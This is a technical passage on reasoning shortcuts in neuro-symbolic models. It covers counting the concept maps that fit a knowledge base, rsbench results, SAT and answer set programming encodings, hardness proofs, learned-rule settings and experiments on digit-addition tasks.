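Takemura and colleagues write in the introduction that fixing the reading of the 1 reduces the eight maps to four. The correct number is two, as their worked example in the appendix shows. Four would be correct if different digits could have the same reading, but then the count would start at 16 instead of 8.

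Takemura and colleagues tested greedy repair on eight rsbench tasks against a version that chooses positions at random. They allowed maps that are not one-to-one and gave each version up to 100 rounds. The table lists how many readings each version had to fix.

| Task | Positions | Shortcuts at the start | Greedy repair | Random repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
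| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 | 8 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 | failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA (synthetic driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 | failed | failed |

The results for MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd agree with the graph rule, which requires one label for the first and two for the second. The procedure is less useful in the lower half of the table than its success rate suggests. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, it fixed as many readings as there are positions, so it labelled everything. All four tasks in the lower half also used only two to eight handwritten examples each, and the full training data might rule out more maps.

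The failures of greedy repair are hard to explain, because the published procedure should always remove every shortcut. Each round fixes the reading at a new position, since a new shortcut cannot be wrong where the reading is already fixed. After at most 21 rounds for SDD-OIA, or 8 for CLE4EVR, every position has its correct reading and no shortcut can remain. Takemura and colleagues suggest that in SDD-OIA each fixed reading eliminates too few maps, but that would not stop the procedure from finishing within 21 rounds. The program that produced the table must therefore have differed from the published procedure.

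### A few labelled examples as prototypes

So far, a label for the digit 4 has meant that the network reads every 4 correctly. In practice, annotators label individual images, and a network can fit one labelled 4 while misreading the others. Marconato and colleagues therefore labelled every 4 and every 9 in the training set. That is about 3,360 images across the 6,720 training pairs, if all 16 combinations are equally common.

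*Right for the Right Reasons* describes a method that needs far fewer labels. The network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space. Each digit has a prototype, which is the average of the points for its labelled images. The probability that a new image with the point z shows the digit c is proportional to exp(−‖z − p_c‖²), where p_c is the prototype of c, so digits with closer prototypes are more probable.

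The paper proves that with one labelled image for each concept value, the number of deterministic optima is the same as if annotators had labelled every image. For MNIST-EvenOdd, ten labelled images would then do the work of thousands. The test in the sum has two parts: the map must read every labelled value correctly wherever it occurs, and the predicted concepts must yield the correct labels. (The printed formula requires each true value to equal all labelled values at once, which is impossible if there are two or more. It should apply the first part only when the true value is one of the labelled ones.)

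The result depends on A1, A2 and a clustering assumption, under which two images have the same nearest prototype if and only if they have the same concept value. The assumption does not require that prototype to be the correct one, so the network could still place all images of a 4 closest to the prototype of the 9.

One labelled image rules this out. If only one 4 is labelled, its point is the prototype of the 4, so that image is closest to the correct prototype. By the clustering assumption, so are all other images of a 4. One label for every digit is therefore enough to identify all ten digits without using any sums.

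The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption, and the theorem does not guarantee that a trained network satisfies it. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, repeated the MNIST-EvenOdd experiment with one labelled image per digit, plus altered copies of those images. The prototype method with the Semantic Loss averaged 85% concept accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. They attribute this spread to runs that collapsed into shortcuts.

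## Counting by computer: SAT, answer set programming and complexity

The counts so far came from closed formulas or from a few equations solved by hand. Many knowledge bases allow neither. In the driving task BDD-OIA, for example, a network that reads each of the 21 binary concepts separately has 4²¹ possible concept maps, or about 4.4 trillion. A program that tested a million maps per second would need 51 days to test them all. Solvers for logical formulas are often much faster, because a single contradiction lets them discard a large group of maps at once.

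### Writing a concept map as a formula

*A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti et al., 2024), the preprint of the rsbench paper, describes the suite's counting program, countrss. Countrss turns the test in the counting theorem into a formula whose variables are either true or false. A SAT (satisfiability) solver determines whether any assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula, and a model counter counts the assignments that do. In logic, a "model" is a satisfying assignment, not a machine-learning model.

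The formula represents the concept map as a matrix of Boolean variables, with a row for each true value and a column for each possible reading. One set of constraints makes the matrix a function by requiring exactly one "true" in each row. A second set contains one label constraint for every concept vector in the training support.

For two-bit exclusive or under shared reading, the matrix has four variables. Let a₀₁ mean "the network reads a 0 as a 1", and likewise for a₀₀, a₁₀ and a₁₁. The function constraints require exactly one of a₀₀ and a₀₁ to be true, and exactly one of a₁₀ and a₁₁. The predicted bit for a true 0 is 1 exactly when a₀₁ is true, and the predicted bit for a true 1 is 1 exactly when a₁₁ is true. The four label constraints are therefore

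- (0, 0): a₀₁ ⊕ a₀₁ = 0
- (0, 1): a₀₁ ⊕ a₁₁ = 1
- (1, 0): a₁₁ ⊕ a₀₁ = 1
- (1, 1): a₁₁ ⊕ a₁₁ = 0

Four variables have 16 possible assignments, and the function constraints leave four of them:

| a₀₀ | a₀₁ | a₁₀ | a₁₁ | Map | Label constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | true | identity | all hold |
| false | true | true | false | negation | all hold |
| true | false | true | false | always 0 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) fail |
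| false | true | false | true | always 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 0) fail |

Two assignments satisfy the whole formula, so the count is 2, as before.

Digits work the same way with a matrix of ten rows and ten columns. The sum 4 + 8 = 12 allows seven pairs of readings and forbids the other 93. Each forbidden pair becomes a short clause, such as one that rules out reading 4 as 3 and 8 as 8 together. The eight sums of MNIST-EvenOdd produce 736 clauses, and the function constraints add 460 more. The resulting formula has 100 variables and 1,196 clauses, which is tiny for a modern solver.

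Under joint reading, the matrix needs a row and a column for every concept vector, so three bits take 64 variables and ten bits take more than a million. The number of label constraints can also grow very quickly. Takemura and colleagues object that countrss has to list all concept vectors. In their Kandinsky example, 18 concepts with three values each have 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, combinations. The objection is fair if all combinations occur in training. Their other example, MNIST-Half, is wrong. Each input shows two digits from 0 to 4, so there are only 25 concept vectors, not 5⁵ = 3,125 as they write, which is the number of possible shared maps.

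### Exact and approximate counting

The countrss program can pass its formula to an exact model counter or an approximate one. ApproxMC is the best-known approximate counter. It adds random parity constraints to the formula, each of which removes about half of the remaining solutions, until there are few enough to list. If 40 solutions are left after five constraints, the estimate is 40 · 2⁵ = 1,280. ApproxMC repeats this several times and reports the median estimate.

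*Rounding meets approximate model counting* (Yang and Meel, 2025) states that counters of this type return a result within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses ε and δ. For example, MNIST-EvenOdd has 1,296 optimal maps under separate reading, so with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the result would be between 720 and 2,333 with probability at least 0.8.

An error of this size hardly matters for a number like 10⁷⁸, but it would matter if we needed to know whether the count is one or two. ApproxMC begins by listing solutions and adds random constraints only if it finds more than a certain number, about 70 for ε = 0.8, so smaller counts are exact.

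Bortolotti and colleagues report no running times for countrss, but they do report counts for two rules on three bits:

| Training data | "All three bits are 1" | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| all eight vectors | 6 | 24 |
| one vector with label 1 | 48 | 192 |
| one vector with label 0 | 336 | 192 |

We can work out which maps the program considers from the single-example counts. In each column, the two counts for a single example add up to 384, or 6 · 4³. This fits the earlier explanation of the 6 and the 24, in which each bit has its own function and the network may output its readings in any of six orders. The counts include the intended map.

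If so, some of the numbers are too high, because the program counts the same map more than once. For example, a network that always outputs (0, 0, 0) ignores its input, so all six orders describe the same map. Without duplicates, there are 272 maps instead of 384. One example leaves 136 maps for parity, and 34 or 238 for the "all three" rule. The counts of 6 and 24 for complete data stay the same, because the labels exclude all constant functions. Any encoding for a model counter has to be checked for this problem, because the counter returns the number of satisfying assignments, which equals the number of maps only if every map has exactly one description.

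### Listing shortcuts with answer set programming

Takemura and colleagues use answer set programming instead. A programmer describes the possible solutions and the conditions that rule some of them out, and a solver finds those that remain. Their solver, clingo, can list them all without extra programming, whereas a plain SAT solver stops at the first one.

The method has four steps: generate all maps, forbid those that violate a constraint, exclude the intended map, and list the rest. For two-bit exclusive or under shared reading, a complete program fits into four lines:

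```
bit(0..1).
1 { reads(B,V) : bit(V) } 1 :- bit(B).
:- reads(0,V), reads(1,W), (V+W) \ 2 != 1.
:- reads(0,0), reads(1,1).
```

The first line declares the values 0 and 1. The second generates the maps by choosing exactly one reading V for every bit B. A line starting with ":-" forbids whatever follows it, so the third line rules out every map under which the readings of a 0 and a 1 have an even sum (the backslash gives the remainder after division). The fourth excludes the intended map. One answer remains, in which the network reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0.

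To allow only one-to-one maps, we add a line that chooses exactly one bit for every reading. The same method works for sums. For MNIST-Half, we replace the third line with four lines, one for each sum in the training data.

The published algorithm first checks that the intended map satisfies the constraints. If it does not, the rules or their translation contain a mistake, and a list of shortcuts would be meaningless. Once the check passes, every map the solver finds is a shortcut. If the solver finds none, the intended map is the only one that fits, at least among the maps the program generates.

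### Results for eight tasks

Takemura and colleagues applied the method to eight tasks from rsbench. For each task, the table gives the number of shortcuts, which is one less than the number of concept maps that satisfy the knowledge base, and the average time over ten runs, rounded to whole milliseconds.

| Task | Shortcuts, all maps | Time, all maps (ms) | Shortcuts, one-to-one maps | Time, one-to-one maps (ms) |
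|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 353 | 1 | 302 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 291 | 0 | 291 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 300 | 1 | 299 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 303 | 0 | 301 |
| BDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | 528 | at least 10,000 | 521 |
| SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 | 528 | at least 10,000 | 523 |
| CLE4EVR | at least 10,000 | 471 | 5,759 | 421 |
| Kandinsky | at least 10,000 | 471 | 3,455 | 377 |

The numbers for the first three tasks match the hand counts of 2, 3 and 36. The one-to-one requirement removes all shortcuts from MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math. However, the labels alone do not prevent the network from giving two digits the same reading, so this result is reassuring only if something else in the training does.

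The times barely reflect how hard the tasks are. MNIST-XOR has four possible maps and MNIST-EvenOdd has ten billion, yet the search took slightly longer for MNIST-XOR. Starting the solver probably takes most of the 300 milliseconds.

For the four tasks at the bottom, the solver was set to stop after 10,000 maps, so the half second is only the time it took to find the first 10,000 shortcuts. A full list could take far longer or be impossible to store.

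The maps for the driving tasks also differ from those in earlier sections. A one-to-one map requires as many readings as positions, so the 21 positions of BDD-OIA must have 21 possible readings, not just "present" and "absent". Presumably each map matches the network's 21 outputs with the names of the 21 concepts, so the output for pedestrians may count as the one for red lights. We therefore cannot compare these results with the figure of 10⁹⁰³ that Marconato and colleagues calculated for the same dataset.

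### What the numbers say about the full training data

A constraint can only remove maps, so adding training examples never increases the number of shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues conclude that the count from a few constraints is an upper bound on the count for the full training data. In particular, if a few examples leave no shortcuts, the full data leave none either.

In the four arithmetic tasks, the constraints cover every sum in the training data, so the counts are exact. For the other four tasks, Takemura and colleagues wrote artificial examples, eight each for BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, four for CLE4EVR and two for Kandinsky. They note that using these examples may overestimate the number of shortcuts, because they miss constraints from rare combinations in the full dataset.

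The result of 5,759 for CLE4EVR is thus an upper bound for one-to-one maps. The entries "at least 10,000" are lower bounds on the number of shortcuts for the handful of examples. That number is itself an upper bound on the number for the full data, so these entries do not limit the true number in either direction. With all its training data, BDD-OIA could have far more than 10,000 shortcuts of this kind or far fewer.

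To keep the search manageable, Takemura and colleagues reduced the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8 by using two figures with two objects each instead of three figures with three. The count of 3,455 is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the original task with its full training data, although they describe the resulting counts as lower bounds. Using fewer concepts may well lower the count, but using only two examples raises it.

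### Why no method is fast for all rules

Solvers handle many formulas quickly, but Takemura and colleagues proved that the general problem is as hard as some of the hardest problems in logic. Their results use three standard classes of problems. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the counting versions of NP problems, which ask how many proofs of "yes" there are. A problem is complete for its class if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no complete problem in any of these classes has a fast method.

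**Deciding whether the count is one is coNP-complete.** It belongs to coNP because a second map that fits is a short proof of a "no" answer, and that map can be checked against the constraints quickly.

Takemura and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any other in coNP by turning an arbitrary logical formula into a task that has shortcuts exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. For each variable, the task has two values, which the network can read correctly or swap. Reading them correctly stands for "true" and swapping them for "false", so every permitted map corresponds to an assignment, and the intended map corresponds to the one in which every variable is true. A map satisfies the constraints if it is the intended one or if its assignment satisfies the formula.

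The assignment that makes every variable true corresponds to the intended map, which is not a shortcut. If only that assignment satisfies the formula, as with "x₁ and x₂", the task would have no shortcuts even though the formula has a solution. The proof avoids this by adding a new variable y and requiring it to be false. The intended map makes y true, so it no longer corresponds to a solution, and each solution of the original formula, extended with y false, corresponds to its own shortcut.

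For example, with the formula "x₁ or x₂", the two variables and y allow 2³ = 8 maps. Three assignments of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the formula, so the task has three shortcuts and a count of four.

**Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.** The same construction proves this, because the number of shortcuts equals the number of solutions of the formula, and counting the solutions of logical formulas is the standard example of a #P-complete problem.

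The constraints in this proof fit the setting of the counting theorem with shared reading, even though they look artificial. Suppose the training data contain a single concept vector, in which every value occurs once, and its label is 1. Suppose also that the knowledge base derives the label 1 from this vector and from all rearrangements of it that encode a solution, and 0 from everything else. The optimal maps are then exactly those in the proof. The problem can therefore be hard even with one training example, if the rule is complicated enough.

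The same difficulty arises under the joint reading. The product formula from the earlier section uses the size of each label class, and computing that size means counting the concept vectors that satisfy a rule, which is #P-complete in general.

These theorems concern the worst case. For sums of two digits under shared reading, the graph of digit pairs gives the count almost immediately, however many digits there are. The theorems imply that a single shortcut like this is unlikely to exist for all rules.

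Takemura and colleagues also prove that a repair problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Annotators offer packages of concept labels, where each package fixes the readings at several positions, and the problem is to remove all shortcuts with as few packages as possible. If there are no other constraints, the chosen packages have to cover every position, which is the set cover problem. The proof depends on labels coming in packages, so it does not show that the problem is hard if each label fixes only one position, as in greedy repair.

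### Searching for one alternative

Developers often need to know only whether the labels determine the concepts, not the exact number of maps. They can check this by excluding the intended map and having the solver search for one other solution, as Takemura and colleagues recommend for practical use.

The search can stop as soon as it finds one shortcut, so it usually takes less time when there are many. Listing all the maps takes longer with each additional map. For a task with 10⁹⁰³ optimal maps, no computer could complete the list, but a second map is easy to find. A developer can also easily check that map by going through the rules and confirming that it gives the right labels.

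The search is slowest when no shortcut exists, because the solver then has to prove that no other concept map fits. By the first theorem, this can take very long for some rules. A model counter has to do the same work in that case, so finding one alternative is never harder than counting them all.

As with the counts, the search should include maps that are not one-to-one, and it should cover only values that occur in training. If it covers other values, the one alternative the solver returns may be wrong only for a digit that never appears in training, which reveals nothing about the other digits.

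### Swapping two values

An even quicker check, which needs no solver, is to swap two readings in the intended map and see whether the new map still gives the right labels. If it does, the new map is a shortcut. Ten digits have only 45 possible swaps, compared with ten billion maps.

For exclusive or, swapping 0 and 1 gives the negation, so the check finds the shortcut. In MNIST-Half, swapping 2 and 3 preserves the sum 2 + 3 = 5, but it turns 2 + 4 = 6 into 3 + 4 = 7. All the other swaps fail too.

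Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if no swap turns a map that fits into another map that fits. They prove that when there are as many values as readings, the constraints must be discriminative for exactly one map to fit, because if the intended map is the only one that fits, a swapped version of it cannot fit.

The condition is not sufficient, as their earlier example with three values that wrap around shows. Each reading must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The table lists the readings of 0, 1 and 2 under every one-to-one map:

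| Map | Origin | Fits the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | intended | yes |
| (1, 0, 2) | swap 0 and 1 | no |
| (2, 1, 0) | swap 0 and 2 | no |
| (0, 2, 1) | swap 1 and 2 | no |
| (1, 2, 0) | shift by one | yes |
| (2, 0, 1) | shift by two | yes |

Every swap reverses the cyclic order of the values, which the constraints do not allow. Two swaps in a row restore the order and produce a shift. The check stops after one swap, so it misses both shortcuts. The same happens if we start from one of the shifted maps.

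The check also fails on MNIST-EvenOdd, a task that researchers use. In a task with sums of two digits, swapping two digits changes every sum that contains exactly one of them, and any sum of one of them with itself. A swap of two digits that occur in training can therefore fit only if they occur only with each other, like the 5 and the 6 in the earlier example with nineteen pairs. MNIST-EvenOdd has no such pair, so it passes all 45 swap tests, although it has 35 shortcuts.

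In 34 of these shortcuts, some digits share a reading, which no sequence of swaps can produce. The remaining one exchanges even and odd digits through five swaps at once. Checking all 10! = 3,628,800 rearrangements of the ten digits would find that one but miss the other 34.

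## Counting when the rules are learned together with the concepts

For many tasks nobody has written down the rules, so the model has to learn them too. Marconato and colleagues distinguish two families of such models in their overview. Some neuro-symbolic systems learn logical rules from data. Deep Symbolic Learning, for example, learns a table that assigns one label to each concept vector. Concept-based models put a simple, usually linear, layer on top of the predicted concepts. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues extended the counting theorem to both families.

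From here on, β* is the label function of the true rules and β is the one the model learns. A deterministic model is now a pair (α, β), and it is optimal if β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training support.

### Which pairs count as intended

A model that learns its own rules has no reason to output "4" for an image of a 4. It can output "7" instead, as long as the learned rules treat a 7 as a four. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept a pair as equivalent to the intended one, (identity, β*), if it differs in only two ways. The network may rename the values of each concept one-to-one, and it may output the concepts in a different order, provided that β undoes both changes. An optimal pair that is not equivalent to the intended one is a *joint reasoning shortcut*. The number of deterministic ones is

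Σ_{(α, β)} 1{ β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in supp(G) } − C,

where C is the number of pairs equivalent to the intended one. If the concepts have n₁, …, n_k values, there are n₁! · … · n_k! ways to rename them. Every group of m concepts with equally many values contributes another factor of m! for the order. For two digits, C is 2! · 10! · 10!, or about 2.6 × 10¹³.

This value of C is correct only if the network can express all these changes. A network that reads both digits with the same function cannot swap the positions or rename the left digits differently from the right ones, so in that case C is 10!.

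### Small cases under shared reading

Under the rule AND, the label is 1 only if both bits are 1. With fixed rules, only the identity fits. The negation turns two zeros into two ones, and AND then gives the wrong label. If the model learns its rules, the negation also fits. It turns two ones into two zeros, so β has to assign the label 1 to (0, 0) and 0 to everything else, which is the rule NOR. The two constant functions still fail, because no rule can assign different labels to identical concepts. There are therefore two optimal pairs, the identity with AND and the negation with NOR. Both are equivalent to the intended pair, so there is no joint shortcut.

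For three-bit parity, the number also rises from 1 to 2. Flipping all three bits changes the parity, and the learned rule can compensate by outputting the opposite label.

Two-bit exclusive or has two solutions in both settings, because flipping both bits leaves the label unchanged. This negation is a shortcut when the rules are fixed but an acceptable renaming when they are learned, so the task goes from one shortcut to none only because the standard is more lenient. The corollary in the 2025 paper that fixing β = β* gives the old number of shortcuts, the count minus one, is therefore true only under the old standard. Under the new definition, the negation with exclusive or is equivalent to the intended pair and has to be subtracted too.

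In general, β assigns each concept vector a single label, which can be any label. A map α therefore belongs to an optimal pair exactly when it never sends two supported vectors with different labels to the same vector.

### Adding two digits

Suppose all hundred pairs of digits occur in training. If α maps two different digits, a and b, to the same concept, then the pairs (a, a) and (b, b) produce the same concept vector, although their sums, 2a and 2b, differ. So α must be one-to-one. Every one-to-one α works and determines β completely, because each of the hundred concept vectors then comes from exactly one pair of digits. This gives 10! = 3,628,800 optimal pairs (α, β), compared with a single optimal map when the rule is fixed. All of them are renamings, so there are no joint shortcuts.

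Bortolotti and colleagues show an addition table that one of their models learned. Output 0 combined with itself gives 8, so output 0 must mean 4. The rest of the diagonal is 6, 12, 4, 18, 2, 10, 0, 14 and 16, so outputs 1 to 9 mean 3, 6, 2, 9, 1, 5, 0, 7 and 8. Anyone who knows that the labels are sums can therefore work out what each output means without any concept labels.

Sparse training data is a bigger problem when the rules are learned. For the sums 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, two maps fit the fixed rule. With learned rules, a map only has to give 1 and 2 different readings, which leaves 10 · 10 · 9 = 900 maps on these three digits. Of these, 720 give each digit its own reading, and the other 180 merge the 0 with the 1 or the 2.

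### When the label is only the parity of the sum

In MNIST-SumParity, the label is 1 if the sum of the two digits is odd. The case with only the digits 0, 1 and 2 is small enough to count by hand. The 1 must not share a reading with the 0 or the 2, because then, for example, 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 would look the same but have different labels. The 1 can have any of three readings, which leaves two each for the 0 and the 2, so 3 · 2 · 2 = 12 maps fit. Six are renamings. The other six merge 0 and 2, so the network only distinguishes even from odd.

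A network that merges 0 and 2 uses two of its three outputs, and therefore four of the nine entries in the rule table. The other five entries can contain either label, so each of these six maps can be paired with 2⁵ = 32 tables. That makes 192 joint shortcuts, or 6 if we ignore differences in the unused entries.

Bortolotti and colleagues used an extended version of the rsbench counting software and got 384 and 12, exactly twice as many, presumably because the software also lets the network output its two readings in either order. The table lists the numbers from their preprint next to exact values that follow from the same reasoning with both orders allowed.

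| Digits | Shortcuts, fixed rules | Exact | Joint shortcuts, all rule tables | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 11 | 11 | 384 ± 60 | 12 | 12 |
| 0 to 3 | 63 | 63 | (1.11 ± 0.05) × 10⁵ | 127 ± 6 | 120 |
| 0 to 4 | 370 ± 15 | 359 | (1.16 ± 0.05) × 10⁸ | 1,400 ± 700 | 1,480 |
| 0 to 5 | 2,980 ± 100 | 2,915 | (4.45 ± 0.19) × 10¹¹ | 17,400 ± 1,300 | 18,060 |
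| 0 to 6 | 25,600 ± 2,600 | 24,191 | (8.08 ± 0.33) × 10¹⁵ | 261,000 ± 14,000 | 273,084 |
| 0 to 7 | 262,000 ± 15,000 | 262,143 | (5.39 ± 0.25) × 10²⁰ | 4,210,000 ± 100,000 | 4,354,000 |

The published entries with a "±" are estimates from ApproxMC, an approximate counter that Bortolotti and colleagues used for the hardest cases. They say the digits run from 0 to N, but their counts match N digits, from 0 to N − 1, so the table above uses that range. They also say they give counts for small versions of MNIST-Add, but the paper includes none. By the same argument as for ten digits, adding the digits 0 to n − 1 under shared reading has one optimal map when the rules are fixed and n! optimal pairs when they are learned, with no shortcuts in either case.

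In the main text, they illustrate the effect of learning the rules with an increase from 64 shortcuts (including the intended map) to about 100,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from unused table entries. Without these entries, the increase is from 63 to 120, and for eight digits the number grows by a factor of about 17. Unused entries do not affect any prediction, but they matter if a person reads the table as an explanation, or corrects a concept by hand and so makes the model look up an entry that was never used in training.

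For all ten digits, 833,763,690 maps fit if one function reads both positions in a fixed order. Only 3,628,800 of them are renamings, so more than 99% are joint shortcuts.

### What extra supervision achieves

Labelling every concept in every possible vector leaves only the intended map when the rules are fixed, but when the rules are learned too, these labels determine the concept map α and not necessarily the rules β. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a biased version of SumParity whose training data never show an even digit on the left with an odd digit on the right. Even if annotators label every digit, the data leave 25 of the rule table's 100 entries undetermined, so 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) rule tables fit.

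Without concept labels, the network can also learn a much simpler solution for the biased data. It maps even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, and the learned rule subtracts the value assigned to the right digit from the value assigned to the left one. This predicts every training label correctly, but an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which is not a valid label.

Developers can also train the rules directly by giving the rule layer true concept vectors and their correct labels. If this covers every vector, β equals β* and the count is the same as for fixed rules. For SumParity with ten digits, that still leaves 2 · 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 maps under shared reading, because the network can read each digit as any digit of the same parity, or read every digit as one of the opposite parity.

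A reconstruction penalty looks more promising in theory. If all pairs of digits occur and the decoder has to distinguish them, a shared α must be one-to-one. It can then only rename the digits, so SumParity would have no joint shortcuts.

### When the absence of deterministic shortcuts is enough

The main theorem of the 2025 paper extends the result from deterministic models to those that split their probability between concept vectors. It assumes that the image determines the concepts (A1), the concepts determine the label (A2), and the rule layer satisfies extremality, the condition on mixtures introduced earlier. Under these assumptions, if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with the highest possible likelihood is equivalent to the intended pair.

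The proof shows that an optimal model must assign probability 1 to the correct label. If a network splits its probability between two vectors with different labels, then by extremality the highest label probability is below 1, so the model is not optimal. A split between vectors with the same label would require two maps that both fit the same β. The published proof rules this out with the claim that only one map fits, but two renamings can share the same rules, as the identity and the negation do for exclusive or.

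The theorem has a more serious limitation, because it covers networks that can express every concept map, and its premise almost never holds for them. Such a network can apply any one-to-one map to the concept vectors, and the learned rules can undo it. With two digits, there are 100! ≈ 9.3 × 10¹⁵⁷ such maps, of which 2.6 × 10¹³ only rename digits or swap positions. The rest are joint shortcuts. The same happens in every task with two or more concepts (of at least two values each), and adding more tasks does not help. Bortolotti and colleagues note in their appendix that all one-to-one maps remain possible even with full support and any number of extra labels.

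Digit addition can therefore have zero joint shortcuts only because the architecture restricts the maps. Under shared reading, the theorem's conclusion still holds if the rule layer adds up probabilities as DeepProbLog does. As with fixed rules, picking any reading with positive probability for each digit gives an optimal map, here together with β. Since there are no joint shortcuts, every such choice must be a renaming, which uses each of the ten readings once. If the 4 had two possible readings, switching only the 4 from one to the other would make it share a reading with another digit. That would be a joint shortcut, so the network must give each digit a single reading with probability one.

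### How restrictive extremality is

Extremality requires that mixing two concept vectors with different labels lowers the highest label probability. The NeurIPS version of the 2025 paper requires a strict decrease, and only the February 2025 preprint allowed equality.

Rule layers that add up probabilities satisfy the condition. If a network gives probability 0.6 to one vector and 0.4 to another with a different label, the labels also get probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A layer that first rounds to the most probable vector violates the condition, because the first vector's label then gets probability 1 although the network gave that vector only 0.6. Deep Symbolic Learning rounds this way, but Bortolotti and colleagues still include it by treating the rounding as part of the concept extractor. For this system, the theorem therefore describes the concepts after rounding.

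Extremality can fail for concept bottleneck models, a common type of concept-based model. These models multiply the concept probabilities by learned weights to get a score for each label, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that extremality holds if, for every concept vector, the weight of one label exceeds all others by a sufficient margin and the remaining weights differ by no more than that margin. In their test of a model trained on digit addition, the condition held for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and the largest violation was about 0.0014.

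Even a model that satisfies extremality would fall outside the theorem, because a softmax never gives a label probability 1. The model can only approach the best possible likelihood as its weights grow, and an uncertain network can approach it too. Suppose there are two labels, and each concept vector gives its own label a weight of 50 and the other label a weight of 0. A network that puts 60% probability on the correct vector and 40% on a vector with the wrong label produces scores of 30 and 20. The correct label then has probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.99995. Complete certainty would give a slightly higher value, as extremality requires, but the difference is too small to push the network much toward certainty during training.

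## Does the count predict what trained networks learn?

A count above one means some wrong maps also satisfy the knowledge base on the training data, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training leads to one of them. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments in the 2023 NeurIPS paper.

### Complete training data

Marconato and colleagues ran the most direct test on three-bit parity and the addition of two digits, with all combinations of concepts in the training data. For each method, they trained networks from different random starting points until 30 had reached a likelihood of at least 0.95. The table shows the share of these networks that had learned a shortcut.

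| | Parity, joint reading | Parity, shared reading | Addition, joint reading | Addition, shared reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal maps | 65,536 | 1 | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 |
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 100% | 0% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

(No number of networks out of 30 gives 82.9%, so that entry must come from a different number of runs. For example, 29 out of 35 would fit.)

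The theorem implies the zeros for optimal networks, and seeing them in trained networks suggests that a likelihood close to the maximum is good enough in these tasks. The high percentages do not follow from the theorem, which would also hold if every network learned the intended map.

However, the count does not give the odds that a network will learn the correct map. Among the joint networks, one of the 30 trained with DeepProbLog and about one in six trained with the Semantic Loss learned to read digits correctly. If all optimal maps were equally likely, this would happen about once in 10⁷⁸ attempts. A plausible reason for the difference is that the networks were convolutional, so they respond to a shape in much the same way wherever it appears. This makes it easier for them to read a digit consistently than to read it differently next to each neighbour. The test also compares only counts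 of one with very large counts, so it does not establish whether networks learn the correct map more often with ten optimal maps than with a thousand.

A later experiment with digit addition gave less clear results. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained the same three methods on six datasets of 30,000 examples, with "easy" and "hard" sums in different proportions. DeepProbLog's average accuracy on individual digits was 23% on the easiest dataset, 53% on the third and 3% on the hardest. They attribute the poor results on the two easiest datasets to instability in DeepProbLog. On four of the six datasets, the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs was at least 20 percentage points. The count is a single number for each dataset and architecture, so it cannot explain why runs on the same data differ so much.

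### Training on 16 pairs of digits

Marconato and colleagues compared several remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, which has 36 optimal maps under shared reading. The table gives F1 scores for labels and concepts, averaged over ten runs. The F1 score combines the fraction of a class's examples that a network finds with the fraction of its predictions of that class that are correct.

| Training | DeepProbLog (labels / concepts) | Semantic Loss (labels / concepts) | Logic Tensor Networks (labels / concepts) |
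|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and reconstruction | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
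| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

When trained with the sums alone, the networks misread almost every digit, while a random choice among the 36 maps would read one in six correctly on average. Training found the intended map less often than chance would in this task, but far more often than chance would in joint addition.

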